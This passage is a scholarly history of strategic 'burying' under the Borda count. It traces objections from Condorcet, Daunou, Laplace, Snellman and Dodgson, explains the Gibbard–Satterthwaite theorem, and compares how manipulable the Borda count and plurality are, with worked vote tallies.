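A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, B wins with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. B would win on any scale that gives more points for first place than for second, because B has eight more first places than A, eight fewer second places and the same number of third places.

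B wins because 69 voters rank B above C and only 60 rank A above C, which more than makes up for B's one-vote loss to A. Burying exploits the same feature of the rule, since votes about a candidate who can't win help decide between the two who can. In Condorcet's example, burying could even correct the result he complained of. If nine of the 30 ABC voters cast ACB instead, B drops to 100 points and A wins with 101. B's supporters could then respond by burying A.

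Condorcet's objection, however, was that the rule could fail when everyone voted sincerely. Barnett describes the method as open to manipulation through the choice of points, but only the people who write the rules can choose the points. Elsewhere in the *Essai*, according to Urken, Condorcet discusses bad faith and the harm that manipulated votes can do. He examines how such votes affect the group's decision and how far requiring a larger majority could offset that effect, but not how an individual would decide to cast a false vote.

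He returned to Borda's method in 1788, in an appendix to a book on provincial assemblies. Brian describes the appendix as a development of the earlier comments, with a simple arithmetical example to show new citizens that mathematics could help them. Brian does not mention insincere voters in his account of the appendix. He finds no evidence that the two men debated the subject, and Barnett knows of no recorded reply from Borda to the criticism of 1785.

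Condorcet's practical proposal of 1788 made much less use of rankings. As *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) describes it, each voter lists a fixed number of acceptable candidates, and the candidate on the most lists wins if a majority of voters listed that candidate. The order of the names matters only in a tie. A voter would therefore have had little to gain from rearranging a list, but could still hurt a strong rival by leaving the name off.

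## 1795 to 1814: the Institute's elections and the reply about honest men

Borda's method had its first long trial in France's National Institute. The Convention, the revolutionary assembly, abolished the royal academies in August 1793 and created the Institute to replace them two years later. According to Aucoc's *L'Institut de France* (1889), a collection of its laws and regulations, the Institute had 144 members resident in Paris. They were divided into three classes: the physical and mathematical sciences, the moral and political sciences, and literature and the fine arts. All had equal rights, whereas in the old Academy of Sciences only the honorary and pensioned members could vote in every election.

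Seats at the Institute were worth competing for, since in 1796 the legislature voted it 1,500 francs a year for each member. Members could also lose their seats for political reasons. In September 1797, after a coup, the interior minister told the Institute to fill five places, including that of Lazare Carnot, a mathematician who had helped lead the government. General Napoleon Bonaparte won Carnot's place that December, and Barnett reports that the Institute elected him by Borda's method.

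### How long the Institute used the method

Writers disagree about when these elections began. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin say that the Academy of Sciences "quickly adopted" Borda's rule, and *Borda count*, an article on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, says the Academy used it from 1784 to 1800. The Academy did not exist for two of those years, so it cannot have used the rule continuously. The starting date may be based only on Borda's reading of his memoir in 1784. Lavoisier's reform plan of 1785 makes some use before the Revolution possible, but it does not show that the Academy held an election under the rule.

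Barnett dates the Institute's adoption of Borda's method to 1795, on the recommendation of the historian and politician Pierre Daunou, while Stefansson (1991), in *Borda's method applied*, dates it to 1796. The dates are easy to reconcile because the Convention founded the Institute on 25 October 1795, but it did not open until 4 April 1796, according to Radical Translations' *Institut national des Sciences et Arts*. Stefansson used the Institute's regulations and examples from its minutes, so 1796 is the safer date for regular use. Jean Mascart's 1919 biography of Borda puts the adoption later, around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (September 1797 to September 1798), according to the short biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda*. Bonaparte was elected that year, so Mascart may have been dating the method from its most famous use.

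The end of the Institute's use of the method is harder to date. In March 1800 Bonaparte, then First Consul of France and briefly the Institute's president, asked for a review of its voting system. Daunou presented his review in July 1801 and published it in 1803. In January 1803 Bonaparte signed an order reorganising the whole Institute. Electowiki's end date of 1800 and Mascart's of year VIII fit the request for a review, and Stefansson's date of 1803 fits the reorganisation. The later date is more likely, since Daunou would have had little reason to attack the method at length in 1801 if the Institute had already dropped it.

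The Institute may not have dropped Borda's method completely even in 1803. Barnett says that after Daunou's report it kept the method for some types of election and used other methods for the rest. Daunou had recommended choosing the method to suit the type of election. The abolition Stefansson describes may therefore apply only to the election of new members. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the societies that had adopted Borda's method had abandoned it, but he gave no names or dates.

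Napoleon played a smaller part than Electowiki suggests when it says he "quashed" the method. He certainly ordered the review that discredited it, which Barnett describes as his only intervention in the Institute's affairs as its president. He also signed the order of 1803, which made the election of members subject to government approval. In his report supporting that order, the interior minister complained of ill-matched subjects and too many small sections. The evidence that Napoleon personally ended the use of Borda's method is weaker. Stefansson says that he "got it abolished", and Mascart blamed his influence. But none of the general acts that Aucoc prints for the years from September 1797 to the reorganisation deals with how to count votes. Aucoc left out many detailed internal rules, so the members could have dropped the method themselves, with or without pressure from Napoleon.

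### What Daunou saw

In his report, Daunou reversed his own recommendation. He wrote that the Institute's experience, especially inside its classes, had shown how electors could abuse the method. He thought it fair for an elector to help a favourite by ranking him first, but electors had also been deliberately putting the strongest competitors at the bottom of their lists. *La pensée politique francophone*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Fribourg, quotes the passage in French.

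This testimony is good evidence that burying happened and that members knew about it. The witness was a member of the Institute and one of its secretaries, and he had no obvious wish to see the method fail, because he had sponsored it. But he doesn't say how many electors buried candidates or name an election that they decided, so his testimony doesn't show how often burying changed a result. A strong candidate's low place on a list doesn't prove bad faith either, because scholars can honestly disagree about a colleague's merit.

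The slides illustrate the abuse with 21 electors and Borda's original scale of 3, 2 and 1 points. Thirteen electors rank the candidates ABC and eight rank them BAC. A wins with 55 points to B's 50 and C's 21. Each of the eight who votes BCA instead of BAC moves one point from A to C.

| B's supporters who cast BCA | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 50 | 21 | A wins |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 26 | A and B tie |
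| 6 | 49 | 50 | 27 | B wins |
| 8 | 47 | 50 | 29 | B wins |

Six insincere electors can therefore defeat a candidate whom 13 of the 21 rank first. They succeed where B's supporters failed in Borda's example, because C is now too weak to win even with the points they take from A.

A's supporters could respond by burying B. If all eight of B's supporters bury A, four of A's thirteen supporters can cast ACB, which lowers B to 46 points and lets A win with 47. But they would have to suspect the plan before the vote, because A loses if they trust their colleagues and vote sincerely.

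Daunou held that any election system should aim to produce both good choices and an exact record of what the electors want. A voter who buries a rival distorts that record even when the result stays the same, because the totals understate support for the rival and overstate it for another candidate.

### The gap between two candidates

Daunou also had an objection that applies when every ballot is honest. Suppose the same 21 electors choose only between A and B, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Thirteen prefer A and eight prefer B, so A wins by 34 points to 29. Then C joins the list, and the thirteen rank C last while the eight rank C between B and A. The totals become A 47, B 50 and C 29, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

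Daunou thought Borda had confused a candidate's rank with how strongly an elector prefers him. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show the order in which an elector places three candidates, but not how much more he esteems one than another. Adding or removing a candidate can change the ranks of the others, but not the elector's relative esteem for any two of them. He therefore held that the electors' general wish between A and B should not depend on questions about anyone else. In this he followed Condorcet, who had complained that Borda's method counts judgements it should ignore.

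The ballots in this example, 13 for ABC and 8 for BCA, are the same as those in the last row of the table, where the eight electors were lying. Anyone counting them would declare B the winner in both cases and could not tell which case it was. An elector can change the gap between A and B just by misplacing C.

Because the result depends on C, someone can also manipulate it without casting a false ballot. A supporter of B who helps draw up the list of candidates can add C, knowing that B's supporters sincerely prefer C to A. Honest voting does not prevent this, so Daunou's two objections need different answers.

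Barnett considers Daunou's criticisms of the points system fair, but thinks Daunou misunderstood Borda's alternative procedure of separate votes on each pair of candidates. Daunou then proposed his own rule, which *Daunou's Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities* (Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura, 2021) describes and analyses. The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If not, it eliminates any candidate who loses to all the others and chooses among the rest by plurality. In the 21-elector example, B's supporters could not stop A under this rule, because 13 of the 21 electors rank A first and A therefore beats every other candidate.

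### "My scheme is intended only for honest men"

In Barnett's account, somebody observed that voters could manipulate an election by burying, or insincerely ranking their favourite's strongest competitor last. Borda replied with what is probably the best-known sentence about his method: "My scheme is intended only for honest men."

The remark is poorly sourced. Writers in English often take it from page 182 of Duncan Black's *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). Barnett writes only that Borda "is famously reported" to have said it, and quotes it from page 130 of Mascart's 1919 biography, published 120 years after Borda died on 20 February 1799. The Fribourg slides give a French version, "Mon scrutin n'est fait que pour d'honnêtes gens", without a source. Neither Barnett nor the slides name an earlier witness, the person who raised the objection, or the occasion.

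Borda died before Daunou's report of 1801 and Laplace's later criticism, so he cannot have been answering either. The remark doesn't suit Condorcet's objection of 1785 either, because that concerned honest ballots. The most likely setting is the Institute between 1796 and Borda's death. He had returned to Paris after the Terror, the Institute was voting by his method, and some of its members, if Daunou is right, were dishonestly ranking their favourites' rivals low. Someone could easily have complained to him. This makes the remark plausible, but it is still hearsay, and no argument about the rule should depend on Borda having used these exact words.

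Without a context, the meaning is uncertain too. The most natural reading is that Borda meant his method only for voters who would sincerely judge the candidates' merit. This agrees with the memoir, which takes sincerity for granted. On this reading, he conceded the objection and limited his claim for the rule. The limit is severe, since an assembly can't know in advance whether its members will vote sincerely. In the example above, the thirteen honest electors lose because six others vote insincerely.

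Borda may instead have been refusing to answer. He blamed the people who abuse the rule rather than the rule itself, and he offered no remedy. A designer who took the problem seriously could have proposed a different scale of points or a second vote between the leading candidates.

Borda may also have been describing his colleagues. "Honnêtes gens" is broader than "honest men" and could mean decent or respectable people in general. If he meant that members of a learned society were such people, he was making a claim about how they would vote, and Daunou's testimony contradicts it. The word "only" is weak evidence against this reading, because it limits the method to a certain group without saying that the electors belong to it.

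Later writers have usually read the remark as an admission that the method fails when voters are dishonest, though the philosopher Aki Lehtinen has argued that the method can serve dishonest voters as well.

### Laplace derives the same points

Laplace thought that probability theory supported Borda's points but still advised against using them. He explains both views in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814, and gives a fuller derivation of the points in *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École normale en 1795*. Despite its title, the printed lesson includes figures up to the end of 1809, so Laplace revised it later, and it doesn't show what he thought of the method in 1795.

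Laplace imagines that each elector has an urn with an unlimited supply of balls and takes out a number for each candidate in proportion to that candidate's merit. If the electors wrote these numbers on their ballots, the candidate with the largest total would be the one the assembly preferred. But a ranking shows only that the first candidate has more balls than the second, the second more than the third, and so on. Laplace therefore treats every set of numbers that fits the ranking as equally likely, and gives each place the average number of balls it would receive.

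A small case shows how the averages come out. Suppose that an elector gives the first of three candidates 6 balls, and gives the other two different, smaller numbers, with at least one ball each. There are ten possible pairs:

- 5 and 4, 5 and 3, 5 and 2, 5 and 1;
- 4 and 3, 4 and 2, 4 and 1;
- 3 and 2, 3 and 1;
- 2 and 1.

The larger numbers add up to 40 and the smaller ones to 20, so the second candidate averages 4 balls and the third averages 2. The averages of 6, 4 and 2 are in the same proportion as Borda's 3, 2 and 1. In general, if the first of m candidates has N balls, the candidate in place j averages N(m − j + 1)/m, so each place is worth N/m less than the one above. Laplace adds that counting is simpler if last place scores 0, which gives the modern scale.

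Laplace's reasoning improves on Borda's own argument for equal steps and meets De Grazia's objection to it. Each elector can place the second candidate anywhere between the first and the third, and halfway is only the average position.

But the average depends on which possibilities Laplace counts as equally likely, as his next problem shows. An assembly must choose among contradictory propositions, exactly one of which is true. Each voter divides a fixed number of balls among them according to how probable each one seems, and Laplace again averages over every division that fits the voter's ranking. For three propositions, the average shares are in the proportion 11 to 5 to 2, so first place is 6 units above second, while second is only 3 above third. On this scale, moving a rival from second place to last would lower the rival's score by a third of the distance between top and bottom, instead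 of half as under the Borda count. Laplace's derivation therefore supports equal steps between ranks only if one candidate's merit does not reduce another's, which he assumes in elections.

### Why Laplace rejected the rule

The derivation assumes that electors rank the candidates "in good faith". Laplace said the method would be the best if they did, but he expected passions, private interests and other considerations unrelated to merit to distort their rankings. Electors would often put the rival they most feared in last place, which would give a great advantage to candidates of mediocre merit.

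Daunou had described how burying helps the elector's favourite. Laplace saw that it can also help a candidate whom nobody wanted. An elector who moves a strong rival to the bottom has to move weaker candidates up, and if two opposing camps do this, the weaker candidates gain points from both.

Laplace gives no figures, but an election with 21 voters shows how this can happen. Suppose that first, second and third places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, and that ten voters rank the candidates ABC, ten rank them BAC and one ranks them CAB. A wins with 31 points to B's 30 and C's 2. Each ABC voter who buries B by voting ACB moves a point from B to C, and each BAC voter who buries A by voting BCA moves a point from A to C.

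| A's supporters who bury B | B's supporters who bury A | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31 | 30 | 2 | A wins |
| 0 | 2 | 29 | 30 | 4 | B wins |
| 2 | 2 | 29 | 28 | 6 | A wins |
| 10 | 9 | 22 | 20 | 21 | A wins |
| 9 | 10 | 21 | 21 | 21 | Three-way tie |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 | C wins |

If everyone in both camps buries the other's candidate, they elect C, whom 20 of the 21 voters like least. The table also shows how this could happen in steps. Two of B's supporters are enough to elect B, and two of A's supporters would then be enough to reverse the result. Each side would have a reason to recruit more people, but C wins only when the last voter joins in. If one of B's supporters had voted sincerely, A would have won.

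With three candidates, the two camps have to be almost equal for this to happen, but a fourth candidate makes it much easier. Suppose Daunou's electorate also has a candidate D, whom everyone ranks last, so that thirteen voters rank the candidates ABCD and eight rank them BACD. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A wins with 55 points to B's 50, C's 21 and D's 0. If both camps bury their main rival, the ballots become ACDB and BCDA. C, whom every voter sincerely ranked third, then wins with 42 points to A's 39 and B's 24.

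With m candidates, if both camps bury each other's candidate in last place and move the same third candidate up to second, that third candidate gets m − 2 points from each voter. A then wins outright only with more than (m − 2)/(m − 1) of the first-place votes, which is more than half with three candidates, two-thirds with four and eight-ninths with ten. Laplace's warning therefore applies most strongly to long lists of candidates.

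Daunou's rule would also elect C in the three-candidate example when both camps bury, because C beats both A and B by 11 votes to 10. Comparing candidates two at a time stops C's position from affecting the contest between A and B, but the contests with C still depend on how voters say they rank C.

Laplace preferred to require an absolute majority, with repeated votes if necessary. He argued that an assembly could then be sure it would not admit anyone the majority rejected. An election might never end under this rule, but he said experience had shown this fear to be groundless, because the general wish to finish soon unites a majority behind one candidate.

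In the example with 21 voters, A and B would start with ten votes each and C with one. C's supporter prefers A to B and can give A a majority by switching to A in the next round. Condorcet had considered this need to compromise a drawback of repeated ballots. But a voter who compromises supports someone he is willing to see elected, while one who buries a rival gives points to candidates he hopes will lose.

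## 1870s to 1975: from a fault of one rule to a fault of every rule

Other mathematicians recommended Borda's points despite Laplace's warning. Lorenz Lindelöf, a professor of mathematics in Helsinki who had studied in Paris, proposed them to his university in 1862 and cited Laplace as his authority. A colleague responded with Laplace's own objection. The article *Plurality, approval, or Borda?* reconstructs their dispute.

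### Lindelöf and Snellman

The quarrel began when the university's governing board voted on applicants for the post of librarian. Finland then belonged to the Russian Empire, and the board could only send the authorities a ranked list of three names, from which they could appoint anyone. The applicant with the most first places went to the top of the list. Lindelöf objected with an example of 24 voters, of whom nine rank the candidates ABC, eight BCA and seven CBA. A heads the list, although 15 of the 24 voters rank A last. If the three places earned 3, 2 and 1 points, B would head the list with 56 points, followed by C with 46 and A with 42.

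Lindelöf's opponent was Johan Wilhelm Snellman, a professor of philosophy and the unofficial leader of the Finnish national movement. Snellman objected to the Borda count's equal steps between places. A voter who ranked Laplace above two mediocrities could put him no further above the first than the first was above the second. Lindelöf answered that every method makes some such assumption. Plurality gives no points for second place, so a voter who prefers Hegel to Laplace must rate Laplace no higher than a mediocrity.

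Snellman also showed how a minority could manipulate the points. Suppose fifteen voters rank the candidates ABC and nine rank them BAC. A wins with 63 points to B's 57. If the nine put A behind C, A falls to 54 and B wins, although 15 of the 24 voters prefer A. B would still win if only seven of the nine did this.

Lindelöf seems not to have answered this objection. *Plurality, approval, or Borda?* calls him careless or less than fully honest for citing Laplace but not Laplace's warning. He could have defended the rule by comparison again, because plurality, the board's way of filling first place, was also open to strategy. In his own example, if two of C's seven supporters vote for B under plurality, B beats A by 10 votes to 9.

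### Dodgson's "game of skill"

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, arrived at the same points independently. *Voting* (McLean, 2019) cites as part of the evidence the copy of Borda's memoir in the library of Christ Church, Dodgson's college, whose pages nobody has cut open. Dodgson proposed the points in December 1873 in *A Discussion of the Various Methods of Elections*, which he wrote within days for a college election.

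In the same pamphlet, he considers letting each elector divide a fixed number of marks among the candidates as they choose. He thinks this would be perfect if electors were public-spirited enough to mark every candidate fairly. But he expects each elector to give all their marks to their favourite, for fear that the others will do the same, which would turn the method into plurality voting.

A ranking prevents this, because with four candidates it must award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Dodgson saw that an elector might still rank a favourite first and bracket the other three as equals to hold them all down. He therefore gave every bracketed candidate the mark that the highest of them would have had without the bracket, which is 2 points here. This removes the reward for bracketing but doesn't prevent burying. An elector can still rank the three rivals separately and give the most dangerous one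 0 points, a possibility Dodgson doesn't mention.

The college tried Dodgson's method. According to records that Duncan Black later found, one candidate, Becker, scored 48 points and another, Baynes, scored 47, but Baynes won a direct vote between them and the college elected him. In June 1874, in *Suggestions As to the Best Method of Taking Votes*, Dodgson withdrew his support for starting with a points count. He now wanted a vote on all the options together and, if none had an absolute majority, votes on two at a time.

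Dodgson gave no reason for the change. McLean presents the Baynes election as the background in *Voting*, but in *Precursors to Public Choice* (2019) he says Dodgson had discovered how easily voters could manipulate the points. The Baynes election is the better-supported explanation, because neither pamphlet mentions burying.

Dodgson made his famous complaint about strategy in *A Method of Taking Votes* (1876), where he was discussing votes between pairs of candidates. He warned that electors who vote tactically make an election "more of a game of skill" than a test of what they want. He then published the best tactic, because he thought it fairer for everyone to know it. Under his rule, an elector who wants neither candidate in a pair should vote against the more popular one.

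For example, suppose that four of eleven voters rank the candidates ABC, four BAC and three CAB. A beats B by 7 votes to 4 and would beat C by 8 to 3 if everyone voted sincerely. But if three of B's supporters vote for C against A, C wins that contest by 6 to 5. B beats C by 8 to 3, so the majorities form a cycle and A no longer wins outright. Voting this way in a show of hands has the same effect as burying A on a ranked ballot.

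Later writers often quote the remark without saying which method it was about. *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies* (Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou, 2016) quotes it as a complaint about strategic voting in general. Dodgson was describing the method he had put in place of the Borda count, so the remark is not evidence that he thought the Borda count especially vulnerable.

Dodgson believed that nobody could prevent such votes, but he proposed to discourage them by collecting written rankings before the formal vote. Electors who didn't know how the others were voting would have less reason to misstate their opinions, and anyone who later contradicted their own written ranking would do so in front of colleagues.

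### Black's compromise

Black, a Scottish economist, drew attention to this history again in 1958 with *The Theory of Committees and Elections*. In the preface, he recalls that he did not know the theory had a history when he first tried to publish his own work on it. The book includes a section on his predecessors and proposes combining Borda's rule with Condorcet's by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score.

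Black did not treat strategic voting as a decisive objection to the Borda count. He knew the objection, since his book quotes both Borda's remark about honest men and Dodgson's about skill, yet he still used Borda scores to choose the winner whenever majority preferences formed a cycle. In 1976 he published *Partial justification of the Borda count*.

Black also had a reason unrelated to strategy for taking Borda's points seriously. Condorcet had treated voters as jurors, each more likely than not to judge correctly. As McLean explains in *Precursors to Public Choice*, Black found that if jurors are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the Borda winner is a better guide to the correct choice than the Condorcet winner. This argument assumes that jurors report their judgements sincerely.

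The political theorists Young and Levenglick called Black's rule "somewhat ad hoc" in 1978, because Black had combined two methods without first asking which properties a good rule should have. Barberà and Bossert respond in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* (2025) by deriving the rule from a set of such properties. Their derivation does not stop voters from manipulating the rule with insincere ballots.

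In the eleven-voter election, A is the Condorcet winner and wins under Black's rule. If all four BAC voters cast BCA, the majorities form a cycle. There is then no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule uses the Borda count, and B wins with 12 points to A's 11 and C's 10. A single voter can also manipulate the rule. In the two-voter election at the start, A and B tie head-to-head, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the voter who casts ADCB gets A elected, just as under the Borda count.

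### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

By the early 1960s, some theorists suspected that voters could manipulate any reasonable rule. Demeze and colleagues credit the economist William Vickrey with arguing this in 1960, and Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson with arguing it in 1961. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in his doctoral thesis. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he couldn't publish it in that form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's paper. His 1975 version connects the result to Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about combining individual rankings into a collective one.

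The theorem says that there is always some election in which a single voter can gain by an insincere ballot, if the voting rule meets these conditions:

- it always names exactly one winner and leaves nothing to chance;
- at least three candidates can win, each with some set of ballots;
- voters may rank the candidates in any order;
- no voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose favourite among the possible winners wins whatever the others do.

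Rules that break one of these conditions can be strategy-proof, but they usually have serious drawbacks. If only two candidates can win, a majority vote between them is strategy-proof, because switching her vote can only hurt the candidate a voter prefers. A dictatorship is also strategy-proof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the result.

Limiting the possible rankings can also prevent manipulation. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of single-peaked preferences, which voters might have about a tax rate. If three voters want rates of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, the middle rate wins. The voter who wants 10 gains nothing by asking for 0, and asking for more than 20 would only raise the result. But an election organiser can't make opinions fit this pattern, and rejecting ballots that don't fit would force some voters to misstate their preferences.

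Letting a voting rule use chance slightly widens the choice of strategy-proof rules. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategy-proof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over procedures in which either at most one voter's ballot matters or at most two candidates can win. An assembly could draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them, but few assemblies would accept either method.

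Gibbard's 1973 result also covers procedures that don't ask for rankings. He proved that, apart from trivial cases, no procedure can guarantee every participant a choice that is best whatever the others do. The result therefore applies to voting in several rounds, provided the procedure always ends with one winner.

### Why the theorem holds

A case with two voters and three candidates shows why such a rule must have a dictator if nobody can ever manipulate it. Suppose the rule always produces one winner, each of the candidates A, B and C can win, and no voter ever gains by casting an insincere ballot.

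1. The winner, x, stays the winner if a voter changes her ballot without moving anyone from below x to above x. Suppose y won after such a change. If her first ballot ranked y above x, a voter who sincerely held that ranking would gain by casting the second ballot. If it ranked y below x, so does the second, and a voter who sincerely held the second ranking would gain by casting the first.
2. A candidate y can't win if both voters rank x above y. Since x can win with some ballots, step 1 means that x wins whenever both voters put x first. If y won while both ranked x higher, y would still win after they moved x to the top, but x must win then.
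3. Let voter 1 cast ABC and voter 2 cast BAC. By step 2, C can't win. Suppose A wins. Voter 2 now buries A by casting BCA. C still can't win, because both voters rank B above C, and B can't win either, or burying would have paid. So A wins although voter 2 ranks A last. By step 1, A then wins whenever voter 1 puts A first, whatever voter 2 does. In short, voter 1 can force A. If B had won at the start instead, the same argument would show that voter 2 can force B.
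4. The reasoning in step 3 applies to any two candidates x and y: either voter 1 can force x or voter 2 can force y. If voter 1 can force A, voter 2 can't force B or C, because they could then demand different winners. Since voter 2 can't force C, voter 1 can force B, and since voter 2 can't force B, voter 1 can force C. Voter 1 is a dictator. If voter 2 can force B, voter 2 is the dictator by the same argument.

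With more voters, a proof can start with two opposing groups and show that smaller and smaller groups can force the result, down to a single voter.

To make burying useless in step 3 of this argument, a rule has to elect A even when a voter ranks A last, and that is enough to produce a dictator. The Borda count has no dictator because burying works under it. For example, with an alphabetical tie-break, voter 2's switch to BCA elects B instead of A.

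### Three candidates and the tie-break

Nurmi (1981) points out in *On the Properties of Voting Systems* that the theorem does not apply directly to the Borda count, because it covers only rules that always name one winner and Borda scores can tie. This explains why the theorem only seems to contradict the earlier result that, with three candidates, no single voter can replace one outright Borda winner with another she prefers.

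But most elections eventually need a single winner. As Conitzer and Walsh explain, adding any fixed procedure for choosing among the tied candidates produces a rule that the theorem does cover. For three candidates, the two results together show that every successful manipulation by one voter involves a tie, either before or after she changes her ballot.

A more elaborate tie-break can't prevent this manipulation, because even if it favoured different candidates on different sets of ballots, the complete rule would still have three possible winners and no dictator. Drawing lots doesn't help either. Under Gibbard's later theorem, only certain lotteries can be immune to manipulation, and the Borda count with a random tie-break isn't one of them. With four or more candidates, a voter can manipulate the count even without a tie.

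### What Borda's defenders gained

Critics already knew that voters could manipulate the Borda count. Daunou, Laplace and Dodgson had each turned to another method, and a critic could still hope that some method would remove the problem. The theorem proved that the alternatives had the same weakness. After 1973, nobody could reject the Borda count merely because a false ballot could succeed, since that standard would also reject every rule an assembly might adopt instead. The theorem supported the kind of answer Lindelöf had given, that the other methods must face the same test.

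Some rules can still be more vulnerable than others, because the proof requires only one election in which one voter can gain. A rule that fails once in a million elections satisfies it, and so does a rule that fails in half of them. The two examples from Helsinki show how much a comparison between rules can depend on the ballots, even when whole groups of voters conspire.

| Sincere ballots | Plurality | Borda count |
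|---|---|---|
| Lindelöf's: 9 ABC, 8 BCA, 7 CBA | A wins, but two CBA voters can elect B | B wins, and no group can elect someone all its members prefer |
| Snellman's: 15 ABC, 9 BAC | A wins, and no group can elect someone all its members prefer | A wins, but seven BAC voters can elect B |

Each professor had chosen an election in which the other's method did badly. Neither the examples nor the theorem shows which kind of election is more common, so a critic can accept the theorem and still think the Borda count is worse than its rivals. *Plurality, approval, or Borda?* takes this position. It grants that all minimally democratic rules are potentially vulnerable but calls Borda's rule especially prone to certain kinds of strategy.

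Vickrey had seen in 1960 that the useful question might be how to minimize the influence of strategy. He thought this might be interesting to analyze but expected "formidable difficulties".

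## 1985 to 2025: how often one voter can succeed

After the theorem, the obvious way to compare voting rules was to count the elections that a voter can manipulate. The usual count is the Nitzan–Kelly index, named after the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jerry Kelly, who published on the subject in 1985 and 1993. It is the share of all possible profiles in which at least one voter can manipulate the result. Each of the n voters can hold any of m! rankings, so

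index = (number of profiles that some voter can manipulate) ÷ (m!)^n

Counting every profile equally means assuming impartial culture, in which each voter draws a ranking at random, independently of the others. This assumption makes close results unusually common, because candidates differ in popularity only by chance. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, object that such indices depend on the assumed preferences and on the numbers of voters and candidates. A figure for four voters and five candidates is a poor guide to other elections.

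### Two voters and three candidates

With two voters and three candidates, there are 36 profiles, few enough to check by hand. If the election breaks ties alphabetically, a voter can manipulate the Borda count in 14 of them. These 14 are seven pairs of rankings, each counted twice because either voter can hold either ranking.

| Manipulator's true ranking | Other ballot | Sincere winner | False ballot | New winner |
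|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | ABC | A, on a tie-break | BCA | B |
| CAB | ACB | A, on a tie-break | CBA | C |
| CBA | BCA | B, on a tie-break | CAB | C |
| CBA | ABC | A, on a tie-break | BCA | B |
| BCA | ACB | A, on a tie-break | CBA | C |
| ABC | BCA | B | ACB | A, on a tie-break |
| ACB | CBA | C | ABC | A, on a tie-break |

The index is therefore 14/36, or about 39%. But only one of the two voters can manipulate the result in each of these 14 profiles, so a particular voter can do so in 7 of the 36, or about 19%.

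Under plurality, one voter can manipulate the result in 4 profiles, or about 11%. In all four, one voter's true order is CAB and the other voter votes for B. If the first voter votes honestly for C, B wins the tie-break, so the first voter votes for A instead, who wins the tie-break against B.

None of these four profiles is among the Borda count's 14, so neither rule is safer in every election. Teplova and Ianovski prove that for any larger numbers of voters and candidates too, some profiles are open to manipulation only under plurality and others only under the Borda count. Which rule is safer overall therefore depends on the probability assigned to each profile.

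The treatment of ties matters just as much in an election this small. Pritchard and Wilson (2007), in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, settle ties by lot. They count a change as a gain only if it neither lowers the chance of the voter's favourite nor raises the chance of her last choice. Only the first three rows of the table then count as gains, since the others replace a three-way tie with an outright winner, or the reverse. If neither the original result nor the new one may be a tie, no row counts, because one voter cannot replace one outright winner with another when there are three candidates.

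| Treatment of ties | Borda count | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 14 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| By lot | 6 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| No ties allowed | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

### Saari's case for the Borda count

In *Susceptibility to manipulation* (1990), the mathematician Donald Saari asked which positional rule gives small groups of voters the fewest chances to manipulate. Defenders of the Borda count have found his conclusion more useful than any other.

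He concentrated on small groups because he thought manipulation usually came from them. In a professional society, for example, few members are likely to try to manipulate a vote or to know enough to plan it. By "small" he meant a small share of the electorate. He suggested that his results hold below about one voter in twenty, which excludes one member of a committee of five.

Saari describes an electorate by the share of voters who hold each ranking, and treats every set of shares as equally likely. He then picks two candidates, A and B, and lets a few voters who prefer A to B vote to help A against B as much as possible. With three candidates, voters whose true rankings are ABC or CAB would both cast ACB. He measures the proportion of electorates in which this puts A ahead of B. He assumes that every pair of candidates is equally likely to be the target, and that the strategic voters are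 equally likely to hold any of the relevant rankings.

How often manipulation succeeds depends on how far the false ballots move the totals and how often the two candidates are close enough for that to matter. Saari grants that the Borda count gives strategic voters the most impact, but he argues that their fewer opportunities more than make up for this. An electorate is vulnerable only if it lies near the boundary between electorates that put A ahead and those that put B ahead. The equal steps of the Borda scale give the regions on either side a symmetrical shape, and Saari reasons that symmetrical shapes have small boundaries, just as a square has the shortest perimeter of all rectangles with the same area.

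He concluded that, with three candidates, the Borda count is the least susceptible of all positional rules. Plurality and antiplurality, in which each voter votes against one candidate, are the most susceptible. Under his formula, plurality is about 23% more susceptible than the Borda count.

But Saari's proof has a mistake. When he calculates the size of the boundary, he leaves out part of the region he needs to measure. Correcting this reverses the comparison with plurality.

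The two rules can be compared on the same scale by giving 2, 1 and 0 points under the Borda count and 2, 0 and 0 under plurality. Under the Borda count, an ABC voter and a CAB voter can each improve A's position against B by 1 point. Under plurality, the ABC voter cannot improve it and the CAB voter can improve it by 2 points, so the average is also 1. The comparison then depends only on how often A and B nearly tie. On Saari's assumptions, the ratio of the chance of a near-tie under the Borda count to the chance under plurality is 25/36 to 5/8, so near-ties are about 11% more common under the Borda count.

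The Borda count does better than plurality when the test is whether any voter at all can succeed. A large electorate will almost always include a CAB voter, whose 2 points under plurality are twice what any voter can manage under the Borda count. The Nitzan–Kelly index uses this test, and exact counts support Saari's ranking of the two rules on it.

### More than three candidates

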